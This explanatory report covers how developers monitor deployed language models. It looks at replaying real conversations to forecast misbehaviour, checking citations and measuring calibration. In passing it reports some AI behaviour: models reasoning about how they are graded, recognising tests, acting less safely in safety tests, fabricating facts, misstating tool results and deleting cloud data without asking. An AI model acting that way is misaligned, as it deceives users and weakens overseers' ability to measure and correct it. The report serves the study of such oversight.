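| Fabricated Facts | Statements presented as true that the model's own reasoning indicates are not | Calibration | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying About Tools | Misstated or invented tool results | Citation accuracy | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
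| Mental Health | Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | Sycophancy | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Replaying old conversations predicted almost exactly the threefold increase in false statements about tools. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth.

These categories would miss most of what went wrong in the St John's wort example. The link led to a real trial, so the chatbot had not lied about a tool, and praising a risky plan falls well short of reinforcing a delusion. Conceals Uncertainty might apply if the model's reasoning mentioned the interaction with the contraceptive pill and its answer left it out. Otherwise, the judge would have no evidence in the reasoning that the model had concealed anything.

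OpenAI says the method could be used for any property of a released model. To forecast omitted caveats, a developer would need a judge that can recognise them, which is much harder to build than the replay. Replaying the start of a conversation with two models also produces a pair of answers, and comparing them can show what one leaves out.

### What a replay cannot reproduce

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. This removed any mismatch in the conversations, so any remaining difference from the live rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replayed answers differently from the live product. OpenAI has since fixed the software.

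Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search may return different pages from one week to the next, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools. It gives that model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier tool results and read-only access to some services. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6 percent.

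Those results came from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Citations in ordinary chats could be harder to simulate, because the model can cite only the pages its search tool returns. If the replay uses a substitute search tool that returns old or invented pages, the results partly reflect that tool instead of the model.

Replay also has the new model write only one answer per conversation, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones. Suppose the woman had first asked about low mood in general, and the new model would have replied by asking what medicines she takes. A replay that starts from her later question about St John's wort would not show this. Sycophancy that builds up over a long chat could go unmeasured for the same reason. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but it had no category for sycophancy.

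A million replays will probably miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing.

### Whether the model notices

Replays look far more like real use to a model than hand-made tests do. GPT-5.2 classed 5.12 percent of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as of real conversations. Williams and colleagues also counted how often the model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls metagaming. This happened in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.076 percent of replays, but in 0.84 to 76 percent of hand-made tests, depending on the type.

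A model's behavior in a test may depend more on what it believes the test is for than on whether it knows it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models working as agents, and all six behaved less safely in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. A replayed conversation contains a real user's request, so the model has less reason to guess at a hidden purpose.

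More recent models seem to notice replays more often. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of them. The figure was 2.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, although that traffic came from a mix of models.

OpenAI gives more weight to a different result, in which a judge shown a real run and a replay mistook the replay for the real one 42.6 percent of the time. That measures whether a judge can tell the two runs apart, not whether the model being tested might recognise the test. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of recognising tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that model's system card.

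### Use in release decisions

OpenAI first tried the method in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, in March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534 percent of answers would comply with the company's harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 answers. The company expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would stop some violations, but Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000. OpenAI used the estimates mainly to look for large increases, and an error of this size would not have hidden one.

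By September it was using replay to compare two models on identical tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and GPT-6 Astra received 34. Excluding tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test made little difference to the gap. Less serious flags, which include overstated confidence, fell from 19.46 percent of tasks with Sol to 13.62 percent with Astra.

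The difference between 34 and 73 flags is too large to be due to chance, but its true size depends on how often the judge flags tasks wrongly. If the judge wrongly flagged one task in 2,000, about 27 flags on each side would be false. The real counts would then be about 7 and 46, a reduction of about 85 percent rather than the 53 percent that OpenAI reports.

### Could outsiders do the same?

Only a developer has access to its users' private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chats, could take their place. Between April 2023 and May 2024, people let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.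 The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the forecast and real rates. Nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could therefore tell a common failure from a very rare one, but could easily miss a doubling in a failure's rate.

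Errors were about 37 times as large for six categories that the paper associates with agents and tools as for the rest. Those six include Conceals Uncertainty, Fabricated Facts and Lying About Tools, which are three of the four categories closest to the failures discussed here. WildChat has few conversations of the relevant kind. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

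Outsiders also can't usually see a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for deceptive behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Without the chain of thought, outside checks on calibration would therefore lose the most accuracy.

Public conversations make it possible to compare models from different companies, which can't share private traffic with each other. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 as a judge to flag anything misaligned in the responses. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and both methods ranked those models in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge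 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

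## How can citation accuracy be monitored?

A computer can detect some citation failures in a fraction of a second, but others take a specialist an hour. In the St John's wort example, the link opens and the trial is real. A developer that checked only those two things would count the citation as sound, even though the trial contains nothing about safety.

### Five checks, from cheapest to dearest

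| Check | Who or what does it | How much traffic it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link open? | A short program | Every answer |
| Do the title, author and date match a real work? | A program that searches library databases, with people confirming mismatches | Every answer that cites publications |
| Does the source contain the claim? | A judge that reads the page | A sample |
| Does the source support the claim as strongly as the answer states it? | A judge, with people for close cases | A smaller sample |
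| Is the source suitable and current? | Mostly specialists, helped by lists of retracted papers and unreliable sites | Lists on every answer, specialists on a few hundred |

Checking a citation takes much more work once a judge has to read the cited page. For a product that gives ten million cited answers a day with 12 citations each, checking every citation would take 120 million readings a day. A random sample of a few thousand answers is enough to estimate citation accuracy, so there is little reason to read the pages cited in every answer. It is still worth checking every answer for dead links, because the developer can remove them before the user sees the answer.

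Developers cannot rely on users to check citations. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Those who do click will notice a dead page much sooner than an irrelevant one. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, points out that a displayed link often shows only that the source exists, not that it supports the claim or suits the reader's situation.

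### Dead links and invented ones

A link can fail because the page has gone or because the model made up the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguished the two using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It classed a dead link as stale if the archive held a copy of the page, and as invented if it held nothing. Across ten models and research agents, which are products that run many searches and write a long report, between 5.4 and 18.5 percent of links failed, and between 3.0 and 13.3 percent of all links appeared to be invented. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

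Stale and invented links need different fixes. About 10 percent of the links from OpenAI's research agent failed, but most of those pages had once existed, so a fresher search index would have helped. To address invented links, developers can restrict the model to citing pages it has retrieved. Checking links against the archive is an imperfect way to tell the two apart, because a real page that the archive never saved will be counted as invented.

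Many sites also block automated requests. In a second test with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6.6 to 17.0 percent of links returned a "forbidden" message, mostly from academic publishers. When the researchers tried such links in a real browser, 99.7 percent worked. Counting the forbidden links as dead would have more than doubled Gemini's failure rate of 4.2 percent.

The rules for what counts as a dead link can change which model looks worse. Under the study's main rules, 9.4 percent of Claude's links and 8.5 percent of GPT-5.1's failed. When the researchers' own link-checking tool classified links for a fifth of the questions, 4.9 percent of Claude's and 16.0 percent of GPT-5.1's failed. A developer that freezes its judge should therefore freeze its link checker too.

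Dead links are fairly easy to repair. When Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch let the three models call the tool and replace bad links, fewer than 1 percent of links in the final answers were confirmed failures, although the tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent. But any working page will pass a link checker, so a developer that adds one should also measure whether the replacement pages support the claims.

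### Matching references to real works

Answers to academic questions often cite a paper by title and author. A program can look up these citations, and people can inspect the ones it fails to find. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 invented references from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Two thirds were entirely made up, and 27 had some false details. Another four had a genuine identifier that leads to the wrong work, which Ansari calls identifier hijacking, so a link checker would pass them.

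Matching programs raise many false alarms, because real references contain typing errors and databases have gaps. Suppose 14 of 10,000 references are invented and the program fails to find 5 percent of the real ones. It will flag about 500 real references and at most 14 invented ones, so at least 97 percent of its flags will be wrong.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported in its first version, in January, that 17 percent of citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The November version replaces that figure with 0.14 percent, or 13 invented references among 9,012. The program used for the first version had made many errors when reading citations from PDF text. None of the 939 citations it flagged was invented, and nine of the 13 invented references were in papers from which it had extracted no citations.

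Checking by hand prevents such mistakes. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspect references in computing-education papers as invented. At one conference, SIGCSE TS, the number of confirmed inventions rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of those meetings.

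Estimates of invented references across science depend heavily on the method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two studies of about 2.5 million papers each. Topaz and colleagues, in *The Lancet*, identified 4,046 invented references in biomedical papers. One paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. They measured how far untraceable titles had risen above their level before language models. This method cannot identify which references are invented, and anything else that made titles harder to trace would inflate the estimate.

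All these studies suggest that the problem has grown, but none gives an error rate for a model. Authors remove some invented references before publishing, many papers involved no chatbot, and readers rarely know which model an author used. A developer can check the references in its own model's answers before anyone edits them.

### Recall, precision and missing citations

A cited source must support the sentence it is attached to, as well as exist and have a working link. The ALCE benchmark by Gao, Yen and colleagues and an audit of generative search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, both from 2023, measure this support.

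- *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing support that their cited sources fully support.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute support to their statements.

Suppose an answer contains 12 citations and 10 statements that need support. The cited sources fully support seven of the statements, so recall is 70 percent. Nine of the citations contribute support, so precision is 75 percent. Two of the three unsupported statements have no citation.

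The model could raise recall by adding two links to each unsupported statement. If two of those statements each gain one useful link, nine statements now have support, but seven of the 18 citations are useless. The model could instead raise precision by keeping only its five safest citations, each of which fully supports a statement on its own.

| Version of the answer | Recall | Precision | Statements with no citation |
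|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 of 10 (70%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 2 of 10 |
| More links | 9 of 10 (90%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 0 of 10 |
| Only the safest links | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 10 |

A developer should publish all three figures. When recall is low, the model is citing too little if many statements have no citation, or citing the wrong pages if nearly every statement has one.

To count missing citations, a judge has to decide which sentences need one. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, the judge requires citations for concrete facts, numbers, comparisons and attributions, but not for introductions, transitions or summaries of claims that already have citations. A claim that needs a citation and lacks one scores zero for recall.

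A model can also raise recall by writing less. If it deleted the three unsupported statements, recall would reach 100 percent. This would improve the answer if the statements were false, but one of them might be the warning about the contraceptive pill. The number of statements per answer is therefore worth tracking, although it cannot show which statements are missing.

### From an answer to a verdict

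A citation-checking pipeline needs five steps.

1. A program splits the answer into separate claims, and a judge marks the ones that need support.
2. The program pairs each claim with its citations.
3. It retrieves each cited page as it stood when the model read it.
4. A judge compares the claim with the page and records full support, partial support, no support or a contradiction.
5. People decide the cases in which two judges disagree, and also check a random selection of the rest to find errors that both judges made.

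The way a program pairs claims with citations affects the result. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Models often cite this way, but the rule will sometimes test a source against a sentence it was never meant to support. If the program paired each citation only with its own sentence, it would find more uncited claims and fewer claims with bad citations in the same answers.

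The judge's instructions must also state how much support is enough. The precision judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* accepts a source if it supports some key points of the statement. The judge that Onweller and colleagues use fails a claim if the source contradicts it, doesn't contain it or leaves it uncertain. Suppose an answer claims that St John's wort cures depression and cites a trial in which the herb relieved mild depression slightly better than a placebo over six weeks. A judge looking for shared key points might accept that citation. To catch the exaggeration, the instructions should tell the judge to compare the claim with the source on the size of the effect, the people studied and the degree of certainty.

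A citation check tests only whether the cited source supports a claim, whereas OpenAI's browsing fact-checker tests whether the claim is correct, regardless of which source the answer cites. A claim that matches its source exactly can still leave out a caveat from the source's next sentence, but that is an omission rather than a citation failure.

### Pages that change or stay closed

Developers have an advantage over outside auditors because their search tools already have the text the model read. Developers can save the relevant passage with the answer. Anthropic's Citations API, which other companies can use in their software, already links each citation to an exact passage in the source document.

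An outsider usually has to fetch the cited page later, when it may have changed. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, for example, evaluates web sources by what they contained at the time of review. A developer who has a saved copy of the page the model retrieved can check the claim against both that copy and the current page. If only the saved copy supports the claim, the page has changed and the model made no mistake, although the user still cannot confirm the claim. If neither version supports it, the citation was wrong.

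When a cited article is behind a paywall, the model may have read text that the user cannot open. The search tool may have had licensed access to the whole article or seen only the abstract. The developer should count sources that the user cannot open separately from those that fail to support the claim.

The checker will still be unable to read some cited pages. Suppose it cannot read 150 of 1,000, and 680 of the other 850 support their claims. The rate is 80 percent among readable pages, but it could be anywhere from 68 to 83 percent among all 1,000, depending on what the unreadable pages contain. Leaving out unreadable pages would affect medical answers more than most, because many journal articles are behind paywalls.

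### Several sources, or none until afterwards

Some claims need more than one source. If an answer compares the sizes of two trials and cites a paper on each, neither paper supports the comparison alone. ALCE tests the claim against all its cited passages together, then removes passages to see which ones contribute. Onweller and colleagues test every claim against every citation separately, so both papers would be judged not to support the comparison.

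Testing sources together can make the judge too willing to accept a claim as supported. For example, one page might explain that St John's wort speeds up the breakdown of certain medicines, and another that the body breaks down a particular drug in a similar way. The answer might then say that St John's wort interacts with the drug, although neither page establishes this. The claim could be correct, but a pharmacist should decide whether the evidence justifies it.

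A model can also write an answer from memory and look for sources afterwards. A search for pages that agree with a finished sentence will often find one, even if most of the evidence points the other way. Such a citation can pass every test of support even though the source did not influence the answer. Saxena and colleagues, as cited by Onweller and colleagues, compared citing during writing with citing afterwards and found a trade-off between coverage and correctness.

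A developer could use its logs to report the share of cited pages that the model opened before writing the claim. Outsiders have to infer this from indirect evidence. In the study by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, the archive had no copy of any dead link from four OpenAI search models. A model that takes addresses from a search index should occasionally pick up a page that has since disappeared, so the absence of such pages suggests that some addresses did not come from search results. The researchers could not confirm this without access to OpenAI's systems.

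### Medical answers and research agents

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a pipeline for checking citations in answers to medical questions. It uses GPT-4 to judge whether a source supports a statement, and these judgments matched those of a panel of doctors 88 percent of the time. Depending on the model, 50 to 90 percent of answers were not fully supported by their cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported.

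The rate for answers looks much worse than the rate for statements because one bad statement fails the whole answer. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since then, so SourceCheckup's method is now more useful than its results.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search products and research agents on 303 questions in August 2025. GPT-5 then checked statements in each answer against all the sources the answer listed, including those not cited for that statement. This can show that a model had the right page but cited a different one, but it requires many more tests. GPT-5's research mode averaged about 142 statements and 18 sources per answer, so checking every statement against every source would take roughly 2,600 tests per answer, compared with about 200 for the citations alone.

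In GPT-5's research mode, 79.1 percent of citations supported their statements, compared with 31.4 percent in its ordinary web search. For Gemini's research agent, the figure is 50.3 percent in the table but 40.3 percent in the text. All these systems have changed since they were tested.

The judge's errors could have distorted these figures considerably. On 100 pairs of statements and sources, its verdicts correlated at 0.62 with human labels. If the set were evenly balanced, a judge that was wrong on 19 percent of the pairs in each class would produce that correlation. Correcting for those error rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula would change 79.1 percent to 97 percent and 31.4 percent to 20 percent. The ranking would stay the same, but the gap between the two modes would be much wider.

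Other figures in the study are hard to reconcile. For Perplexity's research mode, 58 percent of citations were accurate, yet 97.5 percent of relevant statements had no support from any listed source. The published averages imply that each answer had three or four accurate citations but far less than one supported relevant statement. Either most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant, or one of the automated steps went wrong. An auditor would need to read some of the answers to find out which.

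### The newest figures

In the most recent broad comparison, Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models a search tool, instructions to cite and research questions drawn from a set of 130. These are some of the results.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
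| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

More than half of GPT-5.4's citations failed the support test, but a developer that monitored only links would have concluded that the model had no citation problem. GPT-5.4 also did worse than the older GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, which suggests that an upgrade can make citations less reliable.

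When the researchers let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and topics stayed above 92 percent. The figures for the two-call limit probably rest on few citations, since a model that can make only two calls has little to cite. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. A monitor should therefore report long research answers separately from short ones.

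The true support rates may be higher than those in the table. Testing each source separately penalises claims that need two, and the pairing rule penalises sources for sentences they may not have been cited to support. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they do not report its detection or false-alarm rate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, and there appears to be no comparable audit of the GPT-6 generation or its rivals.

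### Whether the source is any good

A source can fully support a claim and still be unreliable. If a model repeats a false story and cites the propaganda site that published it, the citation counts towards both recall and precision. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore measures the credibility of cited sources separately from their support for the answer.

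The largest audit to examine suitability is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems, such as unsupported claims, unverifiable attributions or a lack of any sources, in 31 percent of the answers.

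Google's Gemini accounted for much of that total. Its rate was 72 percent, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 18 percent. Gemini gave no direct link to any source in 42 percent of its answers.

These rates cannot be applied directly to production traffic. Each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which most users would not add. This request probably gave the assistants more chances to attribute claims to the wrong broadcaster. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the audit in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures.

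The journalists noticed problems that a support test would miss. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and Perplexity used a satirical column as a source on why people hate Tesla. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited only sites belonging to the Kremlin and a Russian embassy, none of which mentioned the constitutional changes that had let him stay in office. A list of banned sites cannot solve this problem, because a Kremlin page would be a suitable source for the Russian government's official position.

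The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes researchers who asked an older version of ChatGPT about claims from retracted papers. Its responses described the claims as true, partially true or consistent with research almost two thirds of the time, and as false in 1 percent of cases. A program can easily catch citations of retracted papers by comparing every cited paper with a register of retractions. This check cannot detect whether a sound trial from 2005 is out of date, because that depends on what later trials found.

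Specialists miss citation errors too. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys et al., 2026) lists 20 kinds of error. Ten scientists assessed answers about their own papers, and the list appeared to help them detect citation errors they had previously overlooked. The BBC and EBU's toolkit has a similar list for news that includes invented links, false claims that a source is unavailable and stories credited to the wrong outlet.

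## How can calibration be monitored when nobody knows the right answer?

Calibration is harder to check than citations, where the checker can at least open the source. A developer needs to know how confident each answer in a large batch was and whether it was right. Real conversations rarely contain either fact, though the calculation is simple once a developer has both.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

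A model is *calibrated* if, at every level of confidence, the share of its answers that are right equals that confidence. Similarly, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The developer sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and calculates

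ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90 percent confidence, of which 480 are right, and 400 with 60 percent confidence, of which 240 are right. The first group is right 80 percent of the time, 10 points less than the stated confidence, and the second is right 60 percent of the time, as stated. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

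The *Brier score* looks at one answer at a time. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the example it is

(480 × 0.01 + 120 × 0.81 + 240 × 0.16 + 160 × 0.36) / 1,000 = 0.198

If the developer relabels every 90 percent answer as 80 percent, the calibration error falls to zero but the Brier score falls only to 0.192. The rest of the score comes from the model's failure to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which relabelling cannot change. Relabelling may not change users' decisions either, since a user who acts on every answer above 70 percent confidence would act on the same 600 answers as before. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) reports experiments in which repaired confidence scores predicted errors better but did not always lead to better decisions.

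Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that ECE also depends on the choice of bins and comes out too high in small samples. Suppose a model gives 500 answers at 90 percent confidence, of which 80 percent are right, and 500 at 60 percent confidence, of which 70 percent are right. Putting the two groups in separate bins gives an ECE of 0.10, but putting them in one bin gives zero because the overconfidence in the first group cancels the underconfidence in the second.

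Small samples can cause false alarms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) includes a short program that recalculates ECE over the latest 10,000 answers, starting once it has 100, and raises an alert above 0.05. If the first 100 answers were spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 0.10 by chance, enough to trigger the alert. With 10,000 answers, chance adds only about 0.01. But the program also needs each answer marked right or wrong, and a chatbot's developer lacks that information.

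### Calibrated but useless

If the model in the example had given all 1,000 answers with 72 percent confidence, its calibration error would be zero, because 720 of them were right. But a user would learn nothing about which answers to double-check. Its Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.202.

The problem is clearer in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model with two confidence levels scores 0.62, and the one that always gives 72 percent scores 0.5, the same as guessing. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a released model that runs on users' own devices, found an average stated confidence of 98.8 percent on factual questions and an AUROC of 0.47. Lowering every confidence figure would make that model look less overconfident, but the figures would still give no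 useful warning of wrong answers.

A model can also look well calibrated by answering very few questions. If it replies "I don't know" to 900 of 1,000 questions and gets 90 of the other 100 right at 90 percent confidence, its calibration is perfect. The developer therefore has to count *abstentions*, the questions a model declines to answer because its confidence is low. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the shares of right and wrong answers for models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The other two columns are calculated from those figures.

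| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

Although o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore considers the share of questions answered together with the error rate among those answers, and a monitor should publish both.

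Anyone reporting a hallucination rate should also state its denominator. In OpenAI's table, the rate is the share of all questions that the model got wrong. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, counts only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Its rate is the share of those on which the model guessed instead of abstaining, as the newsletter karozieminski explains. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86 percent on that test and, according to Live in the Future, a record accuracy of 57 percent, so it was wrong on about 37 percent of all questions and abstained on about 6 percent.

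A model that declines easy questions is less useful, so the developer needs to check whether it abstains on the right questions, not just how often it abstains. OpenAI tested this with AbstentionBench, which includes questions that are unanswerable or leave out necessary details. gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53 percent of the cases where it should have, compared with 44 percent for o3.

### Measuring confidence

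A developer can get a confidence figure from four places.

| Signal | What it measures | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | The number the model writes when asked how sure it is | Only if someone asks |
| Hedging words | How certain the wording sounds | Yes |
| Agreement among repeated answers | How often the model gives the same answer again | No |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to produce those exact words | No |

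The signals can conflict. A model may have accurate token probabilities and still write "definitely" far too often. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that users rely on what they can read, so a check on honesty should start with the wording. The hidden signals are more useful inside the product, for example to decide when to run another search.

**Stated percentages** are the easiest to score, but few users ask for them. A developer could replay a conversation and add a request for a percentage, but the result would then come from an exchange that no user saw. The wording of the request affects the percentage, and so does pressure from the user, which should be measured as sycophancy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models are considerably more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Asking "how sure are you of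 that?" in the same chat will therefore tend to produce a higher percentage than asking about the claim in a new one.

To check **hedging words**, a developer needs a judge to sort claims by how certain they sound, and then has to decide what probability each word stands for. If answers containing "probably" are right 75 percent of the time, the model is overconfident when "probably" is taken to mean 80 percent and underconfident when it is taken to mean 70. Reporting accuracy for each kind of wording is safer because it avoids that decision. For example, if claims with "definitely" were right 82 percent of the time and claims with "probably" 79 percent, users could learn almost nothing about a claim's accuracy from which of the two words the model used.

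*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) suggests two simpler figures, the rate of confident wrong answers and the frequency of hedging. Both are needed because a model could bring the first to zero by hedging every answer. Small changes in instructions, such as praising caution or confident brevity, can shift the balance between hedged and confident errors even when the questions stay the same. A new line in a system prompt could therefore make a product sound more confident without changing the model's knowledge.

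One method is to check for **agreement among repeated answers**, on the assumption that a model that is guessing will give a different answer next time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 percent of questions for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44 to 14 percent for GPT-5. Right answers also fell, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini and from 49 to 42 percent for GPT-5.

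This check cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers do not always come from random guessing, because models also reproduce common human misconceptions. If the training data often described herbal remedies as harmless, a model might call St John's wort safe in ten answers out of ten.

**Token probabilities** are the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token, the small pieces in which it produces text. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Each extra token lowers the product, so researchers often take its *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens. The result still depends on wording as much as truth, because a model that is sure of a fact may split its probability among many phrasings. The method works best on multiple-choice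 questions, where the answer is a single letter. GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions after its initial training, but less so after the reinforcement learning that followed.

### Finding out which answers were right

The most widely applicable source of correct answers is a browsing fact-checker, a judge that searches the web for evidence on each claim. It can check claims on most factual topics, but not claims about the user's own life, and it may rely on the same unreliable page as the model it is checking.

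Some replies can be scored later, when the answer becomes known. If a user asks whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month, the developer can store the reply and score it after the announcement. Nobody could have looked up the answer in advance, so neither the model nor the judge could have copied it. However, such questions are a small and unusual part of traffic, and good calibration on interest rates is weak evidence of good calibration on drug interactions.

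For other tasks, a program can check the answer by running code against tests or by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. These checks take little effort and leave little room for dispute. But most users do not supply tests with their code, and wrong code can pass a weak test.

For a question like the one about St John's wort, the developer may need a pharmacist to judge the answer. Experts are slow and expensive, so they can label hundreds of answers rather than thousands. If they label 200 answers that the model gave with 90 percent confidence, the margin of error on the measured accuracy is about four percentage points. The developer should also remove words such as "definitely" before experts judge a claim, since confident wording could influence them as it does other readers.

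The last option is to ask the model the same set of questions, with known answers, every week. Changes in what users ask can't affect the result, so a sudden shift suggests that the model, its instructions or its tools have changed. But the questions may leak into training data, the model may recognise them as a test, and they will not be as easy or hard as real questions. This method is therefore good for detecting a change in calibration, but it gives a poor estimate of how well calibrated the model is in ordinary use.

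People should keep checking a sample of the labels, whatever their source. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that this sample include ordinary answers as well as flagged and borderline ones.

### What OpenAI has measured

In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of using a model with web access to identify major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. The share of claims with an error was 26 percent smaller for gpt-5-main, the fast model that then answered most questions, than for GPT-4o, and 44 percent fewer answers contained a major error. The reductions for gpt-5-thinking compared with o3 were 65 and 78 percent. OpenAI has since replaced all four models.

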